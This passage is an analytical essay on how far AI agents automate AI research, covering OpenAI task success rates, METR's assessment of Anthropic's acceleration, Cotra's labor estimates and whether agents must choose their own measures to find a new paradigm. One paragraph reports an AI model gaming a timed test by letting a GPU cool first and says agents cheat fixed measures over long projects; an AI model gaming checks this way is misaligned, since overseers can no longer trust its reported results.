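Most of the companies' figures concern lower levels of automation. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

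Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its researchers worked. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that coding agents cost up to $23,000 a day for some top researchers. But OpenAI says people still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide what to scale up. Yang, an expert quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), also says that humans decide which part of the code AI should improve.

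Extrapolations from company data give little evidence about the higher rungs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that, if Anthropic's internal trend continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work already automated. If choosing questions and measures takes 5% of a team's time, Claude could lead 95% of the work without choosing any of them.

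Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that benchmark trends already overstate the length of task that agents can manage in practice. In Naam's comparison, the trends imply tasks 33 times as long as agents manage inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as they manage inside Google, at an 80% success rate.

METR's tests from November come closer to the third rung. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An evaluation is a measure, so the first result bears directly on whether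 agents can decide what to measure. But it comes from one task, and the judges were specialists with high standards for this kind of work.

This weakness plausibly arises because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each attempt quickly. A test that takes one minute can reward a model 1,440 times a day, whereas a research direction that takes two years to evaluate gives one reward in that time. Companies may find ways around this, for instance by training models on the history of research directions.

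### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

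Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

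Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. So outsiders can examine the benchmark trend, but not most of the reasoning for attributing it to AI.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated what a doubling would require. Suppose that growth in training compute used to contribute c to yearly progress and better methods contributed m. If compute keeps growing at the old rate and total progress doubles, methods must improve x times as fast, where

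c + xm = 2(c + m), so x = 2 + c/m

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts x at perhaps 2.5 to 3, which implies a c/m between 0.5 and 1, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speedup is uncertain. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor has to grow by a factor of x squared, which is between four and nine. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates a factor of roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

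A tenfold increase in effective labor would be enormous, but Anthropic could have used all of it to improve transformers. The index can't show whether Anthropic did so, because it measures how well models perform, not how they work.

### Whether choosing the measure is the threshold

Of the five rungs, choosing questions and measures is the most plausible threshold for a new paradigm. A new paradigm usually does worse at first on the existing measures, so agents that can't change those measures will keep rejecting it. ASI-Arch, for example, stopped every network that ran more than twice as slowly as its baseline, and its agents couldn't choose a different test for a slow design.

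The history of deep learning supports this only in part. AlexNet beat the older methods in a contest open to both, so the new paradigm eventually won without its own benchmark. Before that, the few people still working on neural networks needed patience more than a new benchmark.

AutoML-Zero is a more direct counterexample, because it found backpropagation while optimizing only a score that people had fixed. But every candidate started from nothing, and none had to compete with a highly tuned rival, as a successor to deep learning would.

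People could try to provide both conditions themselves by setting a general measure, such as how quickly a system learns unfamiliar tasks, and guaranteeing each unusual design a long period of development before comparing it with deep learning. The agents would then stay on the second rung.

In the earlier example of two designs, the usual one scores 90, and the new one starts at 60 but would reach 99 after ten years of tuning, a gain of 3.9 points a year. If the usual design meanwhile gains half a point a year, the new one overtakes it after 8.8 years. Agents that tuned both designs ten times as fast would reach that point in less than 11 months. But if only one unusual design in 100 would improve this much, a company should expect to run about 100 of these projects to find one, a total of 88 years of development at the agents' pace.

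A company could save money by dropping designs that improve slowly. At the agents' pace, the new design gains more than three points in its first month, while the usual one gains less than half a point. But many designs improve quickly at first and then stall, so this rule would also keep a lot of bad ones.

Another weakness of a fixed measure is that, over a long project, agents find ways to cheat on it. Claude Fable 5 let a GPU cool for a minute before a timed test, and a measure of general learning ability would give agents many more chances to do this kind of thing. Somebody would have to notice the cheating and repair the measure, which is third-rung work even if people did it only a few times a year.

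A change of paradigm probably doesn't require agents to choose their own measures, provided people choose good ones, repair them and pay for years of poor results. With that much human help, the first two rungs might be enough. A change that machines made on their own would need the third rung and, in practice, much of the fourth, since an agent that can ask a better question can't pursue it unless it can also keep its project running.

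### Faster progress and different progress

The thresholds companies have written down concern speed. According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

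Such thresholds make sense for a safety policy, because rapid progress can be dangerous whatever design it produces, but they are of little use for predicting a new paradigm. A company could double its pace of progress again with better optimizers and cleaner data, or it could discover the successor to deep learning in a year when its benchmark scores hardly moved, because the new design still performed far worse than existing ones. The growth equations used in forecasting have the same limitation. So does the staged view, in which refinement makes agents good enough to find a new paradigm, because nobody knows how good they would need to be.

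No study has measured how much automation a change of paradigm needs. InnovationEval comes fairly close, since its agents must invent a method they have never seen, but the method is a refinement and people set the target. A better test would use a problem on which a rival method overtakes the familiar one only after long development. Equally capable agents would work on it with different amounts of freedom. Some would be given a fixed score, some could choose their own measures, and some could also control the compute. If only the agents with more freedom found the rival, that would be evidence that a change of paradigm needs a minimum level of automation. The experiment would be expensive because the runs would have to be long enough for the rival to overtake the familiar method.
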